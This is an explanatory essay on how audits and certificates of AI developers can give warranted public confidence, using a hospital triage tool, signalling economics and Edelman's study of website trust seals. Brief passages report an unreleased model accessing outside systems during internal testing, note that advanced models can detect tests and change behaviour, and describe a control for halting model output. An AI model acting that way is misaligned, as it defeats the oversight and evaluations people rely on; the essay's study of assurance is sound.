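# Certification and Assurance of AI Systems as Grounds for Public Confidence in Developers

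## What are certification and assurance, and what are they meant to show?

Assurance is the work of gathering evidence about an AI system or its developer and reporting a conclusion that other people can rely on. Certification is one form of that conclusion, in which an outside body formally states that something meets a published standard, usually for a fixed period. Both serve people who depend on technology they cannot examine themselves. Accountants, testing laboratories and standards bodies developed most of the methods for other purposes, such as auditing company accounts and testing manufactured goods, and governments, companies and researchers are now adapting them to AI.

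Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI triage tool that reads emergency patients' symptoms and records and ranks the patients by urgency. The patients will never see the software. The managers who sign the contract can watch a demonstration, but they have no access to the code or training data and wouldn't know how to judge either. The developer claims that the tool rarely misses a patient in danger. The hospital can take the developer's word for it or look for someone else who has checked. Several different activities are called "checking", and people often confuse them.

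| Term | What it is | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what an AI model or system does | A laboratory runs 10,000 past cases through the tool and counts the urgent patients it ranked too low |
| Audit | A systematic check against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion | An audit firm examines those test results, the developer's error log and its procedure for updates, and reports whether they meet written requirements |
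| Certification | An outside body's formal statement that something meets a published standard | A certifier issues a three-year certificate for the tool |
| Accreditation | Official recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial | A national accreditation body has examined the certifier |

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) formally defines most of these words. Conformity assessment covers any demonstration that a product, process, organisation or person fulfils specified requirements, whoever carries it out. A first-party check is one the developer does on its own tool. A second-party check is done by the hospital, or by a consumer group or regulator on behalf of users. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user.

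ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for third parties, so a developer that "certifies" its own tool has only made a declaration. If the developer hires an outside consultant but controls the work, the work is still first-party. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and treat freedom from bias and conflicts of interest as a matter of impartiality. A certifier that depends on developers' fees can therefore qualify as a third party while its impartiality remains open to doubt. A certificate also carries no legal guarantee by itself. The certifier has to keep repeating its checks for the certificate to stay valid, and can suspend or withdraw it.

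### The parts of an assurance engagement

Auditors call a single assurance job an engagement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) lists five elements that every engagement needs: a relationship among three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

The three parties are the auditee, who is responsible for what is being examined, the assessor, and the people who rely on the result. For the triage tool, these are the developer, the audit firm, and the hospital with its patients. They need not come from three organisations. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, gives the example of a single organisation whose board wants an independent view of what its management is doing. But the report's readers must include someone other than the auditee. A developer that hires experts to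 find weaknesses and keeps their report to itself has bought advice, and the IAASB warns practitioners not to use language that could lead anyone to mistake such a report for assurance.

Criteria are the written requirements that the assessor judges against. "Triages safely" is too vague to be a criterion. A usable one would be "puts at least 98 of every 100 patients who turned out to need immediate treatment in the top category, in every age group", although someone would still have to defend the choice of 98. The people relying on the report must be able to see the criteria, because a favourable conclusion means little to a reader who does not know what the assessor was looking for. Where suitable criteria exist for only part of the subject, the assessor may examine that part alone, and the report may then have to state that it does not cover the rest. A hospital that overlooks this limit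 could mistake a favourable report on data security for one on triage.

Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. A million test cases from a children's clinic would be plentiful but poor evidence for a hospital that mostly treats the elderly. Before accepting the job, the assessor must also expect to be able to get the evidence needed to reach a conclusion, which is hard when a developer treats its model and records as trade secrets.

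Auditors also distinguish between attestation and direct engagements. In an attestation engagement, the developer measures its own tool and the assessor checks the reported figures for material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the assessor does the measuring. A hospital reading that an auditor has "confirmed" a 98 per cent detection rate would want to know which type of engagement it was, because in an attestation engagement the developer may have picked the test cases.

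### Limited and reasonable assurance

The auditing profession recognises two standard levels of confidence that an assessor can have in a conclusion. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, defines both in terms of engagement risk. This is the risk that the assessor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination is materially wrong. For AI, the concern is a false pass, in which a system or developer receives a favourable result it does not deserve.

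Under reasonable assurance, the assessor does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level and then concludes, in positive form, that the tool meets the criteria. Under limited assurance, the assessor does less work and accepts a higher risk. The assessor then concludes, in negative form, that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the tool fails the criteria. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a briefing from Kenya's accountancy institute, describes the same two levels of assurance for companies' sustainability reports.

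The two sentences mean very different things, though a layperson may hear them as equivalent. The value of "nothing has come to our attention" depends entirely on how hard the assessor looked. The IAASB allows limited assurance to range from just above the point where it makes a real difference to a reader's confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Two more of its rules bear directly on AI. First, if a wrong conclusion would have very serious consequences for those relying on it, only reasonable assurance may be meaningful, and missed emergencies would seem to qualify. Second, an assessor who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason. If the triage developer refuses access halfway through, the auditor therefore cannot deliver the weaker report in place of the one the hospital was expecting.

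Accountants devised these grades without AI in mind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It has four assurance levels, and the auditor relies less on the company's word at each higher level.

### Four things a certificate can be about

The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) came out of a collaboration between a University of Toronto institute, the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum. It defines certification as covering organisations and their personnel, systems or products. For AI, it helps to separate the underlying model from the system that uses it, so a certificate could cover a model, a system in use, an organisation or a person. The hospital might find a certificate for any of these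 four in the developer's brochure.

If the certificate is for the model, it records that the model met a standard on a particular set of test cases. The hospital will run that model inside other software, with its own patients, its own alarm threshold and nurses who may not follow the model's ranking. A model that sorts cases well in a laboratory can fail in a ward where staff enter symptoms in shorthand. The Certification Working Group lists this difference between where AI is developed and where it is used among the features of AI that established certification methods handle badly.

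A certificate for the whole system, examined where it runs, comes closer to what the hospital needs, but it can soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep changing models and the software around them, so a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached may mislead within days or weeks. The certificate also does not show how the developer will behave when something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole from one component an "abstraction error". In their account, risk arises from how software, computing hardware and governance interact, and a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer has access to it. Tests of a released product cannot reveal who at the company can overrule the safety team, or how well the company protects its models from theft.

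Certificates for organisations have the opposite weakness, in that they may not show how well a product works. They usually cover a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs an activity. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known such standard for AI. An auditor can confirm that the triage developer assesses risks, assigns someone to handle complaints and reviews its procedures every year, without learning how many urgent patients the tool misses. The Certification Working Group report that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates, although certifiers issue the two under different rules. The group want joint certificates based on examining both the management system and the product.

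Personal certificates attest to training or skill, but a developer may still give certified engineers too little time to test, and a certified auditor may work for a firm that never obtains the evidence it needs. Within the assurance trade, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) distinguishes between certifying individual auditors, certifying a method such as a bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. None of these certifies an AI product, and the roadmap does not cover product certification.

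### Competence and responsibility

For any of these certificates, the underlying question is whether the hospital is dealing with a competent and responsible developer. A competent developer is able to build and run the system well, and a responsible one keeps to its duties and answers for failures.

A developer can be competent without being responsible, or the reverse. Suppose a developer has first-rate engineers and a tool that ranks patients more accurately than any rival's. Six months after the sale, its staff discover that the tool under-ranks stroke patients who speak through an interpreter, and they keep quiet until the hospital has renewed the contract. Now suppose a small firm telephones every customer on the day it learns of an error and pays for the harm. Its staff have not noticed that their test cases overlap with their training data, so the accuracy figures they publish in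 good faith are much too high. The first developer would look better than it is in performance tests, as would the second in a review of complaint handling, but both would put patients at risk.

In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says to look for competence, honesty and reliability in anyone who asks for trust. She says some of her friends are competent and honest but too forgetful to post a letter for her. Responsibility, as defined above, includes honesty and reliability, and adds the duty to answer for what went wrong. O'Neill comes close to this duty in her example of a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers, which she considers very good evidence that it deserves their business.

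### Trust and trustworthiness

O'Neill's larger point in that talk is that we should aim for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, rather than for "more trust" in general. Trustworthiness is a quality of a person or institution, which other people judge when they decide whether to give or withhold trust. Investors who trusted the fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff would have done better to trust him less. O'Neill's 2009 lecture on audit, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, pairs Madoff's case with the opposite error, made by parents who mistrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and exposed children to measles.

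Opinion polls cannot settle whether anyone deserves trust. O'Neill cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90 per cent of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 per cent said the same of journalists. These figures measure attitudes to whole professions, but a patient has to judge a particular doctor and treatment. Evidence of trustworthiness is also harder to gather than evidence of trust. O'Neill thinks this difficulty is fundamental, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness.

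Audits provide indirect evidence for people who cannot judge directly. O'Neill argues that auditing deserves to be linked with trust only because, when done well, it can support trustworthiness and reveal both trustworthiness and untrustworthiness. In her account, it should give institutions a reason to behave better and give outsiders evidence they can use. An audit regime can do one without the other. It might make triage developers more careful but produce reports that no hospital manager can follow, or it might produce a simple badge that everyone understands but that careless developers can easily obtain.

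O'Neill (2002) had already described how audit can do damage in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that British public services had adopted performance indicators because they were easy to measure, which gave schools a reason to choose easier exams and hospitals a reason to shorten whichever waiting lists would shrink fastest. She proposed "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. She did not expect this to remove the need for trust, because every guarantee is incomplete. Auditors can check the accounts, but someone must then ask whether the auditors are trustworthy, and the same question applies to whoever checks the auditors, and so on without end.

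One part of her argument is weaker than the rest. In 2009 she called it startling that trust had fallen in the polls during two or three decades of growing accountability, and took this as a sign that the remedy might be wrong. In the 2013 talk she said that polls over time gave little evidence of a decline, since journalists and politicians had long scored badly and judges and nurses well. If trust did not fall much, she cannot use its fall as evidence against audit. Her distinction between trust and trustworthiness still holds, because it does not depend on a trend. Applied to AI, it sets a standard of warranted confidence, which means confidence that matches how competent and responsible the developer is. A certificate that raised the hospital's confidence in every developer equally would not meet that standard.

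### How the idea entered AI policy

Calls for outside checks on AI developers grew around 2020. In April of that year, Miles Brundage and many co-authors argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that developers should make claims outsiders could verify, and recommended a task force on third-party auditing. The Certification Working Group began its interviews in 2021 and reported in April 2024, concluding that the main obstacle was only partly technical. Standards writers were describing how organisations should make decisions about AI without settling what those decisions should achieve, and the group held that only governments had the legitimacy to settle that. It also suggested that governments license private assessors, later called independent verification organisations.

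A few days earlier the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had published the US government's own accountability report. Its chapter on certification, *Market Development* (2024), takes as models the ENERGY STAR label for efficient appliances and the LEED ratings for green buildings, both of which buyers recognise and use. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a laboratory can measure an appliance's energy use, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AI system is trustworthy. NTIA identifies legitimacy as a major challenge, citing research on certification for police technology, where the communities most affected had little trust in either the police or large technology companies. Twenty-three state attorneys general told the agency that certifiers would have to follow transparent and verifiable policies.

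The UK government treated AI assurance as an industry to build. In 2024 it counted more than 500 companies selling AI assurance, worth about £1 billion a year to the economy, and in September 2025 it conceded that the quality of what they sold was unclear. Some certificates for AI assurance skills existed, but none came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Ministers judged it too early to accredit assurance firms and chose to build a profession first, starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework.

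In January 2026, Brundage and more than forty co-authors expanded the 2020 proposal, calling for auditors to examine the company as a whole, with access to confidential information. They argued that outsiders who see only public products and documents cannot tell whether the promised safeguards exist. Legislators also included outside checks in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and then in the laws of 2026.

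## When does a certificate carry information?

A certificate carries information if learning of it gives someone good reason to change their view of the developer. That depends less on its wording than on which developers applied, which passed, and how many careless ones would have passed too. Economists worked out most of the reasoning years ago, using second-hand cars, job applicants and bond ratings as examples.

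### Hidden quality

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its main example is used cars, some of which are bad ("lemons"). Buyers who can't tell which cars are good will pay only what an average car is worth to them. Owners of the best cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars still on sale then falls, buyers lower their offers, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out as well.

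In Akerlof's numerical version, the market disappears. In dollars, suppose owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and any car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every sale at a fair price would leave both sides better off. But at a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars they value at less than $1,000. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the average falls again and buyers will pay only about $560. Buyers refuse any price *p* for the same reason, because the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer.

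AI developers do find customers, so the extreme case doesn't describe them, but a milder version might. Suppose one developer of triage tools spends a year testing its software on stroke patients and a rival doesn't. If the hospital can't see the difference, the careful developer has higher costs and no advantage over its rival. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) feared this kind of pressure across the industry. They argued that where outsiders can't verify what developers say about safety, developers may cut corners to get ahead, and the public may drift into blind trust or blind rejection.

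Akerlof listed several remedies. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by shopping elsewhere, and licences and diplomas certify skill. He added that the certifier must be credible. A talented pupil gains little from the diploma of a school that employers distrust, and a careful AI developer would gain equally little from a certifier known to pass everyone.

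*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applied this economics to AI and distinguished two kinds of hidden quality. "Credence" attributes show up only over many observations. A single patient can't tell whether the triage tool under-ranks people who speak through an interpreter, but an assessor with thousands of records can. "Potemkin" attributes can't be observed from outside, however long anyone watches. For example, an assessor needs access to the company to find out whether the developer tested the tool thoroughly before selling it. None of the seven AI certification schemes and proposals that Cihon and colleagues reviewed certified the development process itself, a gap that ISO/IEC 42001 has since partly filled.

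The assessor also needs a claim precise enough to be shown false. Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. A promise to follow published rules on data use could qualify. The public may most want to know whether a developer will act in society's interests, but a promise to do so is hard to falsify as it stands. Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims can't be verified, and that a developer's trustworthiness also depends on its values and on how it treats the people it affects.

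### Signals that cost careless developers more

A careful developer can try to stand out by doing something that a careless rival would not find worthwhile. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when this succeeds. He imagined two groups of workers whom an employer can't tell apart. Each worker in the first group is worth 1 to the employer, and each worker in the second is worth 2. Education teaches them nothing useful in this model, but a unit of it takes the better workers half as much money and effort as it takes the weaker ones.

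Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A better worker spends 0.75 on education and is left with 1.25, more than the 1 they would earn without it. A weaker worker would have to spend 1.5 and would be left with 0.5, so they don't get the diploma. The employer can now infer ability from the diploma even though studying did nothing to create it. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers equally well. Below 1, the weaker workers would get the diploma too, and above 2, the better workers wouldn't get it either.

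If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from a diploma. Spence showed that everyone might still get one, because employers would assume that anyone without it belonged to the less productive group. An entry requirement can therefore last indefinitely even if it serves no purpose.

Application fees and paperwork cost careless and careful AI developers about the same, so they don't help distinguish between them. They may even favor a rich, careless company over a small, careful one, because the rich company can afford them more easily. Burdens that fall mainly on careless developers do help, such as having to repair whatever the assessor finds, failing in public, or paying damages when a certified claim turns out to be false. Drawing on management research, Cihon and colleagues similarly recommend that assessments be light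 for applicants who already meet the criteria and that failure hurt an applicant's reputation or sales. Making the whole process more expensive for everyone does not have the same effect. In Spence's model, raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 sorts the workers no better and only wastes more of their money.

### Bayes' rule for a certificate

Even a serious assessor makes mistakes, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect of those mistakes on what a certificate is worth. Call a developer "sound" if it is competent and responsible enough for the job in hand. Then:

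P(sound | certified) = P(certified | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(certified | sound) × P(sound) + P(certified | unsound) × P(unsound)]

The left-hand side is the probability that a certified developer is sound. The figures that follow are invented, because nobody knows what share of AI developers is sound.

Suppose that all developers apply for a certificate, that 60% of them are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones pass. Of 1,000 developers, 540 sound ones and 120 unsound ones receive a certificate. A hospital that knew only that a developer was certified could reasonably raise its estimate of the probability that the developer is sound from 60% to 540/660, or 82%.

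Now suppose the test becomes lenient and 80% of the unsound developers pass. The 540 sound developers share the certificate with 320 unsound ones, and the probability that a certified developer is sound drops to 63%, barely above the 60% the hospital started with. Sound developers pass at the same rate as before, but the certificate has lost nearly all its value to them. How much information it carries depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which has fallen from 3:1 to 9:8. A certifier therefore can't defend its scheme by pointing to how few sound developers it turns away.

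A certificate's value also depends on the share of developers who are sound to begin with. If only 20% were, the strict test would certify 180 sound developers and 240 unsound ones, so most certificate holders would be unsound. A test that works well in an established trade with few unsound firms might work badly in a new trade with many.

False passes can arise in two ways, which Cihon and colleagues call forms of "decoupling". In symbol-substance decoupling, the developer gets the certificate without meeting the criteria. In means-ends decoupling, the developer meets every criterion, but the criteria miss what matters. One of their examples is a rule that requires developers to use a particular dataset, chosen for its demographic diversity, even after better datasets have appeared. The hospital is no better off in either case. But a certifier that checks its accuracy against its own criteria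 would detect only the first kind, so it could publish a very low error rate even if patients were being harmed.

To reduce the first kind of false pass, Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments by qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. They rated self-certification of AI systems low for accuracy because of its conflict of interest, and third-party certification of organisations high because auditors already have methods for it. They rated third-party certification of AI systems high in their summary table but medium in their discussion.

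### When the wrong developers apply

The example so far assumes that every developer applies. In a voluntary scheme, well-known developers with satisfied customers may see no need for a certificate, while doubtful ones may want one badly. Suppose that 40% of sound developers and 80% of unsound ones apply, and that the certifier uses the lenient test. Then 216 sound developers and 256 unsound ones get certificates, so 46% of certified developers are sound, compared with 73% of uncertified ones. A hospital that insisted on a certificate would be less likely to get a sound developer than one that chose at random from all developers.

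| Of 1,000 developers, 600 of them sound | Sound and certified | Unsound and certified | Share of certified that are sound | Share of uncertified that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All apply, strict test | 540 | 120 | 82% | 18% |
| All apply, lenient test | 540 | 320 | 63% | 43% |
| Voluntary, strict test | 216 | 96 | 69% | 56% |
| Voluntary, lenient test | 216 | 256 | 46% | 73% |

A certificate can still be informative despite bad selection. With the same applicants and the strict test, certified developers are still more likely to be sound than uncertified ones, though by a smaller margin. For a certificate to count in a developer's favour, sound developers must be more likely to hold it than unsound ones. Here 36% of all sound developers hold it (40% apply and 90% of those pass), so it starts to count against a developer once the certifier passes more than 45% of its unsound applicants.

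Selection can also work in the hospital's favour. If 80% of sound developers applied but only 20% of unsound ones did, perhaps because they feared being found out later, then 87% of certified developers would be sound even under the lenient test. This is Spence's mechanism, and here the decision to apply separates sound developers from unsound ones more than the test does.

### Trust seals on websites

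The reversal has happened in practice. In the 2000s many websites displayed seals from private "trust authorities", of which TRUSTe, a certifier of privacy practices, was the best known. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared the certifiers' membership lists with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that came back. They installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman used an internet provider's list of about half a million popular sites.

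SiteAdvisor's tests marked 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal as untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without it (2.5%). About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites held the seal but only 0.17% of trustworthy ones did, the opposite of what a seal is supposed to indicate. Nearly 95% of TRUSTe's members were still trustworthy, which might have reassured a shopper who didn't know that sites without the seal did better.

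The association between TRUSTe's seal and untrustworthiness remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of web address, in case members were unusually busy or commercial sites. It also remained when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms, in case members' sites were more complicated and so had more ways to fail an automated test.

BBBOnLine's rival privacy seal did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, which vetted them, whereas TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants reported about themselves. The comparison suggests that closer checking helps, but three failures are too few to prove it, and the difference from uncertified sites isn't statistically significant. The vetting was also slow. The scheme had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and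 it later stopped accepting new applicants.

Edelman suggests that users didn't learn to ignore the TRUSTe seal because some were naïve and others learned slowly, which let worse sites benefit from the reputation that respectable early members had built. His history of the membership fits this account, since none of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% two years later and 3.4% in January 2006. This trend is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because he had to judge past members by how their sites behaved at the time of his study.

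TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements could be true without helping its case. A refusal rate doesn't show whether the right applicants were refused, and a bad site can improve and remain worse than average. (Improvement would of course matter to that site's visitors, but it is a different benefit from telling visitors which sites to use.)

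A better objection to the study is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe were measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy and did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could bundle with its downloads. Edelman answers that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. If he is right, much of the problem was means-ends decoupling, which stricter enforcement of the same rules would not have fixed.

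TRUSTe's checking of privacy practices also seems to have been lax. It investigated Gratis Internet in 2004 and cleared it, but New York's attorney general later established that the company had sold 7.2 million people's personal details in violation of its own privacy policy. From January 2003 TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints about its members and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed, so readers have some reason to be cautious about his choice of measure.

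A hospital buying an AI triage tool can ask the developer far more questions than someone signing up for a free ringtone can ask a website's operator. But website visitors had SiteAdvisor, which could measure the behaviour of certified and uncertified sites alike. To run Edelman's test on an AI certificate, a researcher would need a similar measure of how sound developers are, covering both those with the certificate and those without it.

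### Shopping for a certifier

Developers can usually choose among certifiers, and *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) explains why those with weaker products may choose tougher certifiers rather than more lenient ones. In the model, the owner of a technology chooses a certifier, who studies it and either endorses it, perhaps after asking for changes, or declines, and users then decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse but more persuasive when it does. Users need little persuading to adopt an attractive technology, so its owner can choose a friendly certifier, while the owner of a less attractive one needs a tough certifier's approval. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, an empirical study by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found a pattern consistent with the model, in which better standards tended to come from bodies that were friendlier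 to the technology's sponsors.

A hospital shouldn't conclude, then, that a developer with a friendly certifier must have a poor product. But in this model, a developer benefits from choosing a tough certifier only if users can tell it from a soft one. Otherwise, the developer takes a greater risk of refusal and gets no extra credit for passing.

Refusals are often secret, which makes matters worse. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) describes sellers who apply first to a demanding certifier and, if refused, try progressively easier ones. Scientific journals don't announce which papers they have rejected. Bond issuers could appeal against a rating they disliked and, if they lost, pay the agency a "break-up fee", after which the agency might never publish the rating. Some entrance examinations, such as the SAT, did disclose a candidate's earlier attempts.

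Secrecy about failed attempts can weaken a certificate even if no certifier lowers its standard. Suppose every developer applies for the strict test described earlier, and those who fail can try another equally strict certifier without disclosing the failure. If the certifiers' mistakes are independent, 51% of unsound developers will have a certificate after two attempts and 66% after three. The share of certified developers that are sound falls from 82% to 74% and then to 70%. Real certifiers probably share some blind spots and some strengths, so repeated attempts might help unsound developers less. Repeated attempts would help them more if they learned which certifiers tended to miss their particular faults.

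The hospital would also learn more about developers without a certificate if refusals were published. In the voluntary scheme with the lenient test, 73% of uncertified developers are sound. That figure combines the 440 that never applied, of which 82% are sound, with the 88 that applied and failed, of which 27% are sound.

Certifiers still have reasons not to disclose rejections. In a later version of the paper, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) explain that sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection and that secrecy can strengthen a leading certifier's market position. When buyers can't see who was rejected, they may suspect that a seller with a second-rank certificate failed to get a better one, which makes the better one more valuable.

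### Making certification compulsory

A government can stop unsound developers from dominating the applicants by requiring every developer to apply. In the example with the lenient test, this raises the share of certified developers that are sound from 46% to 63% and lowers the share of uncertified developers that are sound from 73% to 43%, so a certificate once again counts slightly in a developer's favour.

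Making certification compulsory raises the number of unsound developers with certificates from 256 to 320, because those that had stayed away now apply and mostly pass. If the law also bars uncertified developers from selling, it removes 80 unsound developers from the market, along with 60 sound ones. Every remaining developer has a certificate, so it no longer helps the hospital choose between them, and the share of sound developers in the market rises only from 60% to 63%. With the strict test, the same law would remove 280 unsound developers and the same 60 sound ones. Compulsion is therefore worth having only if the test is good, since otherwise it does little except add expense.

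Compulsory certification also removes the useful kind of selection, in which a developer gives the hospital some evidence by volunteering for an inspection it might fail. And once being refused a certificate means losing the whole market, a developer that fails has a strong incentive to look for a more lenient certifier. A compulsory scheme that lets developers shop around and keeps refusals secret could therefore return towards the lenient case. Cihon and colleagues cite evidence from other fields that mandatory programmes achieve higher compliance, though voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective. Higher compliance means the criteria are met more often, but it doesn't show that they are the right criteria.

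Edelman's proposed remedies for website seals address false passes more directly. He suggested that certifiers who fall below a reasonable standard of care should be liable for their worst mistakes, since otherwise a certifier earns a fee for passing an applicant and may lose nothing by being wrong. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its seal. He also suggested that regulators make certifiers publish complaints, or collect the complaints themselves, and discussed government licensing of certifiers. Brundage and colleagues considered licences for AI auditors too, but doubted that one licence could cover such varied methods and uses, and thought narrower licences for particular specialisms might work better.

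Each of these measures requires someone to discover the false passes, and complaints will reveal only those that cause harm the victim can see. A patient the triage tool ranked too low may never know it. A regulator could estimate the missing number more directly by sending certifiers tools with known faults and counting how many pass.

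## What evidence would show that a developer is competent and responsible?

An assessor can tell sound developers from unsound ones only with evidence that would differ between them. A well-written safety policy may not help, since a careless developer can easily copy a competitor's. Other evidence is harder to fake, though most of it is more useful for judging either competence or responsibility than for judging both.

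| Evidence | What it can establish | What it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies | What the developer has undertaken to do | Responsibility, weakly |
| Records | Whether staff did what the policies require | Both |
| Test results | What the system did on particular cases under particular conditions | Competence |
| Staff interviews | How people really work, and what happens when they object | Both |
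| Incident history | What went wrong and how the developer responded | Both, especially responsibility |
| Outcomes after release | What happened to the people who relied on the system | Competence |

A policy is useful mainly because outsiders can hold the developer to it, so its exact wording matters. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison lists "commitments" to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the protections are ready. But it lists only "intentions" to test models in ways that don't underestimate what they can do, and a developer can drop an intention without breaking a promise. Policies also have limits that are easy to miss. For instance, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and only some risks from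 models it uses internally.

A developer's policies can also become outdated. OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that its safety rulebook was out of date and that it was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal testing. Even if an auditor had correctly confirmed a month earlier that OpenAI was following its rulebook, the finding would have provided little assurance.

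Records are better evidence than written policies because they show whether staff followed the policies. If a developer of triage software requires a doctor to approve every update, the assessor can ask for all the approvals from the past year. Staff can write approvals after an update is released, so the assessor should choose which ones to inspect and compare them with records that staff had less reason to tamper with, such as the software's timestamps. Twelve approvals signed the afternoon before the audit would suggest that staff wrote them for the audit.

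Test results are the most direct evidence of competence, but a developer can choose easy cases or run a test many times and publish the best score. It can also overestimate its model by mistake, for example when the test cases overlap with the training data. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) warn in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that advanced models can increasingly detect a test and adjust their behaviour to it. A good score also doesn't show how the developer would have responded to a bad one.

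Staff can often say whether a developer is competent and responsible. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and said the problem was the company's culture, not a missing rule. He thought the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. An auditor reading the 12 reports might never have learned of his concern. Still, Robinson is one witness, and former staff may have grievances while current staff may fear for their jobs. An assessor should therefore choose whom to interview, speak to them without managers present, and look for records that confirm or contradict what they say. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with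 four outside research groups in November 2026, and its protocol includes discussions with employees.

An incident history is easy to misread because a developer with no recorded incidents may have an excellent product or may have nobody looking for faults. How long the developer took to tell its customers about each fault is more useful evidence. The developer in the earlier example, which concealed the fault involving stroke patients until the hospital renewed its contract, would have had an internal message about the fault dated months before it first warned customers. Few other documents would be as strong evidence of its sense of responsibility.

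Patients care about outcomes after an AI tool is released, but these take time to measure and have several causes. A ward with experienced nurses may get good results with a poor tool because the nurses overrule it. The developer can also publish results only from the hospitals that did best, and may have replaced the model by the time anyone has collected the figures.

### Controls that look right and controls that work

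A control is a rule or mechanism for preventing or catching a particular fault. Auditors ask two things about it. One is whether its design is suitable, meaning that it would do its job if it worked as described. The other is whether it operated effectively, meaning that it did work, each time it should have, over a period such as six months. (SOC 2 reports, which accountants issue on companies' data security, come in two types that follow this division.)

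OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a control that illustrates the difference between auditing a design and auditing its operation. A central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An auditor might need only a diagram and a few conversations to judge the design, asking whether the order reaches every machine that runs a model, who can give it overnight, and how much harm a model could do in 35 seconds. To judge the operation, the auditor would need records of real halts and unannounced drills. Those records might show that 39 of 40 drills succeeded and one took four minutes because an engineer had moved the job to new machines that nobody had connected to the system, a fault the diagram would not have revealed.

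The number of drills the auditor examines also matters. If a control fails 5% of the time, an auditor who checks 25 randomly chosen uses has a 28% chance of seeing no failures. With 60 uses, the chance falls below 5%. Rare failures are therefore easy to miss, and even rare failures may be unacceptable in a critical control.

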